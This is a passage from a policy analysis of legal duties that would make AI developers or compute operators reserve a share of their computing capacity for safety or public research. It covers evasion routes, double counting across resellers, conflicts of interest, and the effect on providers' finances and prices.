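Developers can also buy results from each other. Lifland (2026) discusses this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, when considering a limit on how soon a company may use its new models internally. Auditors would need to check that the company wasn't bringing in the results of AI research done outside it, either by a model it had already released or by other developers' public models.

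A developer might pay for a rival's model to write its research code. The rival would correctly record this as service to a customer, which would count towards its 70% minimum. The buyer would get help with capabilities research, but the compute used to provide it wouldn't be counted as the buyer's own. Both companies could therefore comply with rules that covered only the compute each one used.

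Another option in the August paper avoids this problem. It would allow companies to use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project's wording covers any AI that conducts or assists with the research, so a rival's model would also have to be at least nine months old. Because the rule limits an activity, it applies regardless of whose machines do the computing. It doesn't reserve any compute, though the group suggests that a government could combine it with a safety minimum.

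Buying results from outside weakens a safety reserve less than it weakens a cap on capabilities research. A developer that uses all 100 units of its own compute must still reserve 25 of them for safety, however much outside help it buys. Its reserve shrinks only if outside work replaces some of its own compute. Under a cap, any outside help with capabilities research adds to what the developer can do within the limit.

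### Capacity abroad and developers below the threshold

If 30 of the 100 units are abroad and the law counts only domestic machines, the reserve falls to 17.5 units. If the duty falls on the company, the law can avoid this by counting the company's compute worldwide. The government may find it harder to inspect a foreign site, but it can still require a company within its jurisdiction to report what it uses there.

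A foreign developer with no domestic business is harder to reach, even if it rents domestic machines. Renting across borders already happens on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that remote access provides roughly a fifth of China's AI compute. It also reports that a US export rule from November 2026 classifies companies by their ultimate parent but doesn't yet cover a Chinese company renting in Virginia. A reservation duty limited to American developers wouldn't cover that company either.

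The AI Futures Project calls unmonitored capacity outside an international agreement "dark compute" and recommends acting early to keep the amount small. For domestic rules, it thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough.

Size thresholds create a different gap. If the law covers only large developers, ten small companies with 10 units of compute each could use all 100 units and reserve none. This may matter little if the duty is meant to support safety research, since a quarter of a small company's compute would not support much. But if the duty is meant as a cap, exempting small companies that work close to the frontier could weaken it considerably.

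New companies can also grow quickly by renting, since they don't have to build a data centre first. A threshold based only on last year's figures could miss a company for most of its first year of large-scale training. The law can instead cover any company that crossed the threshold last year or plans to cross it this year.

### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies, with much less emphasis on individual models or how people use them. Its sample statute covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper gives the fullest case for keeping obligations on developers, although it doesn't propose a compute reserve.

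Ball and Ramakrishnan devote much of their argument to the weakness of rules based on models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the same month OpenAI released o1, which can improve its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, so training compute became a worse guide to what a model could do. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

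Training compute is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generates synthetic data, and whether a developer should count work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the line between training and service also becomes unclear. A reserve based on all the compute a company uses avoids these questions when calculating the total, since all of this work counts, but an auditor still has to answer them when deciding which category the work belongs in.

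Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, can concentrate on the product, because what a drugmaker does after a medicine leaves the factory usually doesn't make that medicine more dangerous.

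This reasoning fits a compute reserve well. The company's leaders decide how to divide its capacity among research, customers and safety, and that decision covers many models and data centres at once. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool. A duty attached to one model would end when the company replaced that model, and a duty attached to one site would cover only part of the pool. A duty on the company would cover the whole pool and let the company choose which machines to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss regulation in general, so applying their argument to a compute reserve is an inference.

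They also have practical reasons for a spending threshold. Companies' budgets change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers could revise the threshold less often, and people without technical training can follow the changes more easily. A high threshold also spares start-ups and lets a government with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. The law could instead use spending on compute alone, or combine the two measures.

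A billion dollars is a fairly low threshold for companies that rent their hardware. At the roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour that Google pays SpaceX, a company could rent about 10,000 GPUs for a year with that money, less than a twentieth of the number at Colossus 1. If it rented them for research, the rent alone would meet the threshold, without counting salaries.

A spending test may even cover tenants more reliably than owners. Tenants pay rent every year, while owners pay most of the price of their chips at the start. If the law counted money when it was spent, an owner could cross the threshold the year it bought its chips and fall below it later while still using them. Spending on salaries and electricity would reduce the difference, as would spreading the purchase price over the chips' life. The sample text doesn't say which accounting method to use. A company that received free chips from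 an investor could also use a lot of compute while spending little.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try splitting their spending among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. They point to four ways American law already deals with such arrangements. Courts can "pierce the veil", disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law has a test for treating several companies as one employer, and banking regulators look at common control. They think bad-faith attempts to evade the rule would be especially obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

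They are probably right about a developer that suddenly divides itself into five companies, each just below $1 billion. But some of these doctrines work slowly, because a court has to examine the facts after something has gone wrong. A reserve needs a total that the company can calculate every month, so the statute should define the corporate group in advance and leave unusual cases to the courts. The four doctrines also concern companies with close legal or business ties, so they offer little help with an independent contractor that sells data on ordinary commercial terms.

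Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously another objection, that their approach could leave out too many companies. Dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer for companies below the threshold, but argue that the largest developers would still create risks of their own and need regulation.

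### What the company approach leaves open about rented hardware

The spending threshold determines which companies the law covers, but not how much compute they must reserve. A developer could spend $5 billion on renting compute and clearly qualify, yet have to reserve nothing if the duty counted only machines it owned. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the regulation would require, which could range from simple disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. A legislature that adopted their threshold would still have to decide whether to base the reserve on the compute a developer owns or the compute it uses.

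The law would also have to cover cases where a supplier withdraws. Suppose the developer owns 40 units, rents 60, and keeps all 25 of its reserved units among the rented ones. If the supplier ends the contract, the developer has to reserve 10 of its own 40 units, but customers and other researchers are using all of them. It would be in breach until it moved some of that work, even though the supplier had caused the problem. The law could allow a few weeks for the move or require developers to keep part of the reserve on hardware that no supplier can take back. The second option would be expensive for a developer that owns no hardware.

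A developer could also fail to report some of its machines, however good the definition is. If it has 100 units but reports only 80 and reserves 20, its accounts show the required 25% while the true share is 20%. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify how much compute the company has as well as how it divides it. For rented machines, the supplier knows how much capacity it has provided. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies could do as intermediaries in AI regulation.

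## Why bind whoever runs the hardware, and where does that argument fail?

A supplier that knows how much capacity it has provided could also carry the duty itself. Every working chip has a company that keeps it running, whoever rents it. If the law required each of these companies to reserve a share of its machines, the total reserve would stay the same even if a developer sold its chips, changed suppliers or moved work to a sister company.

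### The arithmetic of a duty on capacity

Let K be an operator's capacity in H100-equivalents and r the share that the law requires every operator to reserve. With n operators, the total reserve R is:

R = r × (K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ)

Suppose three operators have 100, 60 and 40 units of computing capacity and each must reserve 25%. They reserve 25, 15 and 10 units, or 50 in total, regardless of who rents the hardware. If a frontier developer renting 60 units from the largest operator leaves and ten small companies take 6 units each, the operators must still reserve 50 units. A duty on frontier developers would lose 15 units, a quarter of 60, because the new tenants are too small for it to cover.

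The total changes only when operators add, retire or move hardware, or when the law covers different operators. If the smallest operator had its 40 units abroad, out of the law's reach, the other two would owe 40. Heim and colleagues warn that a country acting alone may drive both providers and customers to places with looser rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly notes that developers can get around checks tied to hardware location by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A tenant's departure weakens a set-aside less than it weakens a check on developers, because the machines left behind still count.

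Hardware is easier to regulate than the other things AI development needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data, algorithms and skilled people. Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much power: 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A regulator can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free. Reserving chips only makes sense because two users can't have the same computing power at the same time.

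Sastry and colleagues also point to the concentrated supply chain. In 2024, TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. That concentration helps a government track new chips, but a duty on operators depends on concentration among the companies that run the chips. The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute. If they ran all of it and the law reached all of it, a 25% duty would reserve about 18% of the world total.

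Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues note that learning this would require the owners to monitor and report it, which raises privacy concerns. This difficulty matters less for a duty to reserve capacity than for a use cap, because K doesn't depend on what the chips are doing.

Existing leases are a bigger problem than one would expect from the formula. At Colossus 1, a 25% duty would require SpaceX to reserve 69,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic has contracted for the whole site, so SpaceX has none free there. SpaceX could take machines back from Anthropic, wait for the contract to end, find the reserve at another site or persuade Anthropic to use part of Colossus 1 for the required purpose. In the last case, Anthropic would carry out a duty that SpaceX owed. A legislature could avoid breaking contracts by applying the duty only to new leases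 and renewals, but much of the market would then be exempt until its multi-year leases expired.

The sum also doesn't show where the capacity is. If three operators reserve 25, 15 and 10 units, the total is 50, but no single reserve is large enough for a project that needs 30 connected units. The law could let the two smaller operators pay the largest to hold all 50. R would stay the same, but half of the largest operator's machines would then be in the reserve.

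### What cloud companies can do for a duty on developers

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for companies that provide compute. As securers, they protect models and data with guards, locks and firewalls. As record keepers, they store information about who uses their machines and how much, most of which they already collect for billing. As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has reported. As enforcers, they restrict or withdraw access when a customer breaks the rules.

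None of these roles requires a provider to give up capacity. Heim and colleagues compare providers with airlines, which keep records of passengers, check their identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. A reservation duty would be more like making the airline hold a quarter of its seats for certain passengers. Heim and colleagues also say their proposal complements rules on developers. It therefore supports having cloud companies enforce a developer's reserve more than it supports making them hold their own, though this is an inference, since the four roles weren't designed for a reserve.

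Suppose a developer owes 25% of the compute it uses and reports using 80 units. If its suppliers' records show that it rents 60 units and an inspection finds 40 more in its own buildings, the regulator knows that the report omits 20. The regulator could then order the suppliers to withhold further capacity until the developer corrects the figure, so the suppliers would help enforce the duty without owing the reserve themselves.

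The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar division of duties for training. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access to a large cluster. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the provider's role to inference, on the grounds that the companies that supply training clusters also supply the machines that run finished models.

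*Beyond Training* also reports an objection by a writer named Alexander, who argues that very capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete. Anyone can download such a model and run it on hardware outside the big clouds. This is a serious objection to using providers to control which models people run, but a weaker one to reserving chips for researchers, who can still use them whatever other people run elsewhere.

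Other recent papers question whether providers could do the monitoring. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that know-your-customer rules for cloud companies conflict with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that making cloud companies track very large uses of inference would be more intrusive than watching for big training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what the customer is doing. It also expects distributed computing, which spreads one job over many places, to weaken such schemes.

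These doubts apply mainly to the verifier's role. An operator that reserves a quarter of its machines only has to know whether the people using that quarter qualify, which they can show when they apply. It doesn't have to inspect the other three-quarters.

### Why a set-aside doesn't slow research much

The operator's ignorance of how the other three-quarters is used is also the approach's main limit. If the frontier developer rents 60 of the 200 units and other customers rent 140, a 25% set-aside leaves 150 for all of them. If the developer outbids everyone else, it keeps its 60 and the others share 90. If every customer loses a quarter, the developer still has 45 and can use all of them for capabilities research by serving fewer of its own customers. In both cases, the operator's duty doesn't limit what the developer does with the machines it rents.

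Worldwide, the developers would have even more room. Setting aside a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 15 million, nearly two and a half times what the five leading developers could use at the end of 2025. Prices would rise, and other companies need much of that capacity for their own products, so the developers might well lose some of theirs, but the law wouldn't require them to cut their research.

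The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum shares do limit research, because they apply to each developer's own compute. The group's simplest option, a temporary pause, would raise the minimum share for customers from 70% to 100%, and any compute customers didn't want would sit idle.

Operators could reach a comparable result only by reserving almost all their capacity. A 15% cap on capabilities research would let the developer with 60 units use 9 of them for that research. To guarantee the same limit through set-asides alone, the three operators would have to reserve 191 of their 200 units, which would shut out almost every other customer.

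Proposals that mainly aim to stop dangerous research therefore restrict the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. Members would track chips and verify how they were used, but only to check that everyone kept to the limits.

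A government that controls the total supply of AI chips can slow AI development without looking at individual workloads. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the new cutting-edge AI chips and then sell or lease them at a chosen pace. In one illustration, the reserve fills half of every order from the past six months and keeps the other half for at least another six months. This differs from a set-aside by operators because the government can withhold chips from the whole market. It is also far more drastic, since governments would need a lot of money up front, the stored chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, and officials would gain power over the pace of an entire field.

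The Institute for Progress wants policies for pacing AI to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A set-aside imposed on operators fits these criteria poorly, because it would take machines from a hospital running an existing model as readily as from a frontier laboratory. If the aim is public access instead, this breadth is useful, because the government can draw on the whole industry without deciding whose research is dangerous.

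### Who gets the reserved machines

Somebody has to decide who uses the 50 units that the three operators set aside. If the law left this to the operators, one that also develops models could give the reserve to its own laboratory and call the work safety research. An operator could also offer outsiders whatever it had failed to rent, at times when nobody wanted it. So the law has to specify who qualifies, how long they may use the machines and who chooses among applicants when there are too many.

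There would probably be too many applications. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. That is roughly 335,000 hours per application, or 38 GPUs running for a year, which is modest by the standards of frontier developers. The 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 could supply all the hours in 13 days, and a quarter of them could do so in about seven weeks. But the applications came from start-ups in one country, and cheap capacity would attract many more.

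The applicants also wanted the machines for different purposes, including drug discovery, cybersecurity and frontier AI models. A fund for economic growth can support all of these, but a reserve for safety research would have to reject most of them. A reserve that accepted companies building frontier models could speed up capabilities research with compute taken from other customers.

Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some existing capacity, at subsidised prices, for AI work in poorer countries, but they don't say who should have to provide it. They raise the same difficulty, warning that it would be hard to tell whether the capacity reached the intended users and to keep others from taking it. Recipients also need people who can use the machines, and some oversight, since badly supervised funding has supported needlessly risky research in other fields.

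A government could avoid some of this by giving researchers money and letting them rent what they need. Sastry and colleagues mention that many economists prefer cash to in-kind help. Cash works less well when suppliers won't sell the kind of contract a small user needs, as happened to the start-up looking for 120 GPUs for two months. If supply is fixed in the short run, grants also push up prices for everyone, while a set-aside at least guarantees that some machines go to the chosen users.

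Only developers can supply their unreleased models for research, so the choice of who receives reserved capacity for that work is much narrower. One solution is to give the current tenant first claim on the reserve if it uses the machines for safety research. At Colossus 1, Anthropic would keep every machine and devote 69,000 H100-equivalents to safety research. SpaceX would be responsible for the reserve but would have to rely on Anthropic or an auditor to know what was running on it.

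### Which company is the operator?

Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for developing and running AI, and they focus on companies that own and operate data centres. That is clear enough when one company does both. But a finance company may own the chip, a landlord may own the building, a neocloud may run the machine, and a developer may rent it on bare-metal terms. Each of the four could be "the operator" under a plausible legal test. The comparison below is inferred from the powers these companies have.

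| Test for "operator" | Company bound | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Finance company | Put conditions in the lease | Has no access to the machine |
| Control of the building | Landlord | Cut the power | Can't give the chip to another user |
| Control of scheduling and power | Neocloud | Assign the machine to a different customer | May have leased it out for years |
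| Full control of a rented machine | Developer | Decide what runs | Duty moves whenever the lease does |

Ownership is the easiest of these to prove, because lenders insist on good paperwork. If the law covered every owner, a sale and leaseback wouldn't reduce the total capacity subject to the duty, because the finance company would take on the duty when it bought the chips. But the finance company could meet that duty only by writing a reservation clause into the lease. If the lessee ignored the clause, the finance company could sue or repossess the hardware, but neither would give a researcher a working cluster that month.

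Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can, in the crudest case, exclude others by disconnecting it from the network or the electricity supply. A colocation landlord can therefore shut users out directly by turning off a rack. But a company running a reserve must also let particular people in, and the landlord has no way of giving a university an account on that rack.

The company that controls scheduling and power is best placed to reserve capacity. Cloud companies already withdraw access from individual customers, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible, and they can use the same systems to give a machine to someone else. But the statute has to define scheduling. In a bare-metal rental, the neocloud decides which customer gets the machine, and the customer decides which job runs on it. If the law defined the operator as the company that "schedules workloads",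 the neocloud could claim that its customer, the developer, was the operator. A better definition would be the company that decides which customer has access to the machine and can end that access.

The one real advantage of binding the bare-metal tenant is that the tenant knows what the work is for. But this turns the rule back into a duty on developers, with the same arguments about thresholds and corporate groups. It would also let the parties decide who bears the duty by choosing the type of contract. A neocloud could pass the duty to a customer by switching it from virtual machines to bare metal, and if that customer was foreign or too small for the law to cover, nobody would have to reserve capacity on those chips.

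Anthropic Direct uses leased chips in facilities that other companies operate, so who owes the reserve can depend on how the rule defines an operator. A test based on ownership would bind the lessor. A test based on who employs the technicians would bind a contractor that has no right to use the chips. If Anthropic controls access to the machines, the scheduling test would bind Anthropic, a developer, as the operator of hardware it neither owns nor maintains.

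### Counting each chip once

Cloud capacity often passes through several companies. Suppose operator A has 100 units and rents 40 of them to reseller B, which rents the same 40 to reseller C, which rents them to start-ups. If every seller has to count the capacity it sells, A counts 100 units, B counts 40 and C counts 40, for a total of 180 when only 100 exist. If A may subtract what it rents to other cloud companies, and B and C are exempt because they run no hardware, no one counts the 40 resold units.

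| Counting rule | A counts | B counts | C counts | Total reserve at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every seller counts what it sells | 100 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| A subtracts rented units, resellers exempt | 60 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| One duty-bearer per chip | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The reserve can also be counted twice. If B sets aside 10 of its 40 units, and A includes those 10 among its own 25, the two companies report a total of 35 reserved units when only 25 exist. The regulator would have no reason to suspect either report on its own.

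Making one company responsible for each chip would fix both errors, but the rule needs a default company and a way to transfer the duty. The default could be the company that controls customers' access to the machine, which is A in this chain. A could transfer the duty for 40 units to B only if B accepted it in writing and the law also covered B. A would then have to reserve 15 units and B 10, keeping the total at 25. Until B accepted, A would have to reserve all 25. Because leases can start and end mid-month, the records would have to assign each GPU-hour, not just each chip, to one company.

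The regulator would also need to know which chips the companies meant. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, and each chip has a unique identifier added during production. Adding one cheaply without damaging the chip remains an open problem. The registry would record who has the hardware, but capacity can pass from company A to B to C without the chip leaving its rack. For a reservation duty, each entry would also have to name the company currently responsible for the reserve.

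A simpler check would start with the site. If inspectors count 100 units in A's building, the companies' declarations for that building have to add up to 100. Declarations of 60 from A and 40 from B would match. If A declared 60 and nobody declared the rest, the regulator could count the missing 40 as A's. Resellers would still have to keep records of their customers, even if they didn't have to reserve capacity themselves. According to Heim and colleagues, US rules proposed in 2024 would have required American cloud companies' foreign resellers to keep such records, though to identify foreign customers.

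Another kind of double counting arises if the law binds both operators and developers. Suppose a developer rents all of A's 100 units and both companies face a 25% duty. If A first takes back 25 units for university researchers, the developer has 75 left and must reserve 18.75 of them for safety research, which makes a combined reserve of 43.75 units. If the law lets one unit count toward both duties, the combined reserve can be as low as 25. That would be reasonable if both duties were meant to support safety research, but it would make little sense for a university's drug-discovery project to reduce the safety research the developer owes.

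### Developers that run their own machines

If the law bound only companies that rent capacity to others, developers could avoid it by running their own hardware. While xAI used Colossus 1 for its own models, it would not have had to reserve any capacity there. Once SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, SpaceX would have had to reserve 69,000 H100-equivalents, although the chips and the building were the same.

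Heim and colleagues close this gap by defining compute providers to include companies, such as Meta, that use most of their computing capacity themselves. They say a large technology company shouldn't be able to escape the definition by calling its use internal. Under that definition, the operator of Colossus 1 would have owed the same reserve before and after the change of tenant.

An operator duty on a company like Google or Meta is much easier to justify if the reserve is for public access than if it is for safety research on frontier models. The company can give outside researchers machines from its other products without taking any from its AI laboratory. If the reserve is for frontier safety research, counting the company's whole fleet can demand too much of the laboratory, just as a duty on a developer's corporate group can.

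Outside users also bring security risks, since a frontier developer's clusters hold unreleased models that others would like to steal. The developer could place outsiders at a separate site if the duty applied to its total capacity, but a duty on each site would force it to admit them everywhere or build strong barriers inside every cluster.

When a company supplies its own computing capacity, regulators also lose a second set of records to check. When Anthropic rents from SpaceX, both companies know how much capacity was rented, and a regulator can compare their accounts. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm, or have close financial ties as Anthropic and Amazon do, because both profit from rapid AI progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for these cases,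 and in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Without such measures, Google could report a block of TPUs as reserved for universities while DeepMind trained on it, and no other company would have invoices to contradict the report.

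## Should hyperscalers and neoclouds carry the same duty, and who would pay?

A neocloud that trains no frontier models has less reason than Google to pass off its own research as a university's. It also tends to have less cash, fewer customers and more debt, so reserving the same percentage of its capacity could hurt it more. Whether hyperscalers and neoclouds should carry the same duty therefore depends partly on who ends up paying for it.

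### What each kind of company could give up

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash, while neoclouds need outside funding, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Most of that funding used to come from lenders, but a growing share now comes from customers who pay in advance. Hyperscalers can also spread the cost of lawyers, records and audits over far more chips.

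A neocloud such as CoreWeave may have little money to spare for reserving capacity. For the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion, an operating profit of $207 million, net interest expense of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million. It has about $46.9 billion of debt, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

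Suppose CoreWeave had given away a fifth of its capacity that quarter, and its revenue had fallen by a fifth while its costs stayed the same. Revenue would have dropped by $732 million, turning its operating profit into a loss of $525 million. Even giving away 5% would have cost $183 million, nearly all of the profit. CoreWeave could still have paid its interest, because its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $2.26 billion. But it would have had much less left to replace ageing chips.

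Hyperscalers can free up capacity by taking machines from many products, but a reserve at Google would still take chips from somebody who wants them, because its own researchers are short of chips. Hindustan Times reports that Google cut the computing allocation of Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated that long-term research got too little computing power.

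CoreWeave also has little spare capacity, though perhaps some. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described capacity as "sold out" in August (Gerut, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, 2026). In November he told analysts that CoreWeave could sell everything to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026). A reserve could use the chips CoreWeave held back without breaking any contract, but the company would lose the chance to rent them out later at a higher price.

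### Conflicts of interest and security

Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its rivals, could restrict its access to computing capacity or change their prices, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*. A duty to reserve capacity could give them a lawful reason to do so.

Suppose a hyperscaler has 100 units of capacity, uses 60 for its own models and rents 40 to a rival developer. A 20% duty requires it to reserve 20 units. If it takes all 20 from the rival, the rival loses half its capacity and the hyperscaler's laboratory loses nothing. If both give up the same share, the laboratory loses 12 units and the rival loses 8. A statute could require this proportional split, but a regulator would need to see the hyperscaler's internal allocations to enforce it.

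A hyperscaler would have some financial reason not to take chips back from a tenant. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $276 billion to these three suppliers: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it, so Google would probably lose rent on any chips it took back. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it might instead take the chips from a tenant in which it has no stake.

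Neoclouds also have conflicts of interest, because they depend on a few large tenants. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) disclosed that one customer provided 45% of its revenue and another provided 20%. A year earlier, a single customer had provided 72%. If CoreWeave had to choose which customers' machines to put in the reserve, it would have a strong reason to spare its largest customer.

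For both hyperscalers and neoclouds, it would be safer for the provider to run the machines and an outside body to choose the recipients and set the rule for whose capacity shrinks. Researchers could then apply for reserved chips without describing their plans to a competitor.

Security is another reason to treat providers differently. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes tests of clusters from 25 providers between April and July. At some providers, the testers could see information about other tenants or break out of the part of a machine assigned to them. The providers had supplied the clusters for testing, so the sample wasn't random. SemiAnalysis says it either confirmed the fixes itself or received written confirmation of them.

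Nanos and colleagues also found that Microsoft and Google pay outsiders six-figure sums for reporting the most serious flaws, but knew of only one neocloud, Together, that runs a paid programme. Frontier developers protect themselves by renting whole machines and generally giving the neocloud's staff read-only access.

Read-only access makes it harder for the neocloud to move part of a leased cluster into a reserve. The tenant would have to hand over specific machines, and someone would have to wipe them before a university used them. A law could require the reserved machines to be physically separate from other tenants' machines and to meet a minimum security standard. A neocloud that couldn't meet the standard could pay another provider to hold its share.

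### What happens if small providers are exempt

Exempting small providers would spare them costs they may be unable to afford, but it would also give them a price advantage. Suppose large providers hold 800 units of capacity and must reserve 20% of it, while exempt providers hold 200. The reserve is 160 units. If the exempt providers grow to 400 units and the large ones shrink to 600, the reserve falls to 120, although total capacity is unchanged.

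In a sold-out market, this would happen gradually as companies bought new chips, because the exempt providers would have no free machines for new customers at first. An exempt provider could rent out every chip it bought, while a large provider could rent out only four in five, so the exempt provider could afford to pay more for chips, power and buildings.

Exempting neoclouds as a class would leave a particularly large gap. CoreWeave reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power in the third quarter. At Colossus 1's ratio of about 276,000 H100-equivalents to 340 megawatts, CoreWeave would have around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This figure is rough because chips differ in efficiency and companies measure power differently, but it is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from neoclouds.

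A threshold should therefore depend on a company's capacity, whatever it calls itself. It also matters whether a provider that passes 20,000 H100-equivalents must reserve 20% of its entire fleet or only 20% of its capacity above that threshold.

| Provider's capacity (H100-equivalents) | Reserve if passing 20,000 brings in the whole fleet | Reserve if the first 20,000 are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 0 | 0 |
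| 21,000 | 4,200 | 200 |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,400,000 | 280,000 | 276,000 |

If the duty applied to a provider's whole fleet once it passed the threshold, a provider that grew from 19,000 to 21,000 would have only 16,800 left to rent. It would do better to stop growing or to split into two companies. Exempting the first 20,000 prevents that sudden loss and reduces the reserve very little at a company of CoreWeave's size.

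The figure of 20,000 is only an illustration, though a cluster of that size draws enough power to be hard to hide. The law would have to count companies under common control as one, or a single owner could claim the exemption many times. Even then, fifty independent providers with 20,000 each would hold a million H100-equivalents and have no duty to reserve any. They would struggle to supply a developer that needs 100,000 connected chips, but they could serve finished models well.

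### Why the provider might not bear the cost

The law can make a provider responsible for the reserve, but it can't easily stop the provider from charging its customers more. Suppose a provider rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If it has to give away 20% of them, it must charge $2.50 an hour for each of the remaining 800 to keep earning $2,000 an hour.

A provider that charges a price p and reserves a share r of its chips has to raise its price to p ÷ (1 − r). If the starting price is $2, a 5% reserve raises it to about $2.11, and a 25% reserve to about $2.67. The percentage increase in price is always larger than the percentage reserved, because fewer chips have to bring in the same revenue.

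Whether customers will pay $2.50 depends on their alternatives. If the duty covers only this provider, they can rent elsewhere for $2. If it covers every provider, a fifth of the chips leave the paid market and customers bid against each other for the rest. The table assumes that supply is fixed, that all prices can change and that the people who receive free chips weren't paying for chips before.

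| If the price rises by 1%, customers want | New price per hour | Revenue from the 800 chips |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% fewer chips | $2.24 | $1,789 |
| About 1% fewer chips | $2.50 | $2,000 |
| About 0.5% fewer chips | $3.13 | $2,500 |

In the first case, the provider and its customers share the cost. In the last case, the provider ends up better off because the law requires every competitor to withhold chips at the same time.

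Recent prices suggest that customers have found it hard to do without chips. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and then by another 10% before the end of September, according to IBTimes Australia. The combined increase is 37.5%, more than the 25% in the example. Gulf News reports that rents for older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% from the previous quarter.

But CoreWeave made those increases without any duty. A provider that already charges as much as customers will pay can't add another 25% just because the law has reduced its revenue. The duty raises prices only by taking chips off the market, and new supply from exempt or foreign providers would weaken that effect.

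Large developers can absorb an increase in compute prices more easily than small ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. A 25% rise in compute prices would have added about $2.2 billion to its spending, including $0.6 billion to serve customers. The compute cost of serving customers would have risen from about 15 cents to 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

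Anthropic might have to bear that increase itself. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has signed long compute contracts while its customers can leave at any time. A start-up would have less money to absorb the increase. One investor told the Wall Street Journal that such a company could go bankrupt if it buys too much capacity, or stunt its growth if it buys too little.

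### Contracts signed before the law

A provider can't raise a price it has already fixed by contract. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 chips are on long contracts at $2 an hour each and the other 200 go into the reserve. The provider earns $1,600 an hour and has nobody to charge for the missing $400.

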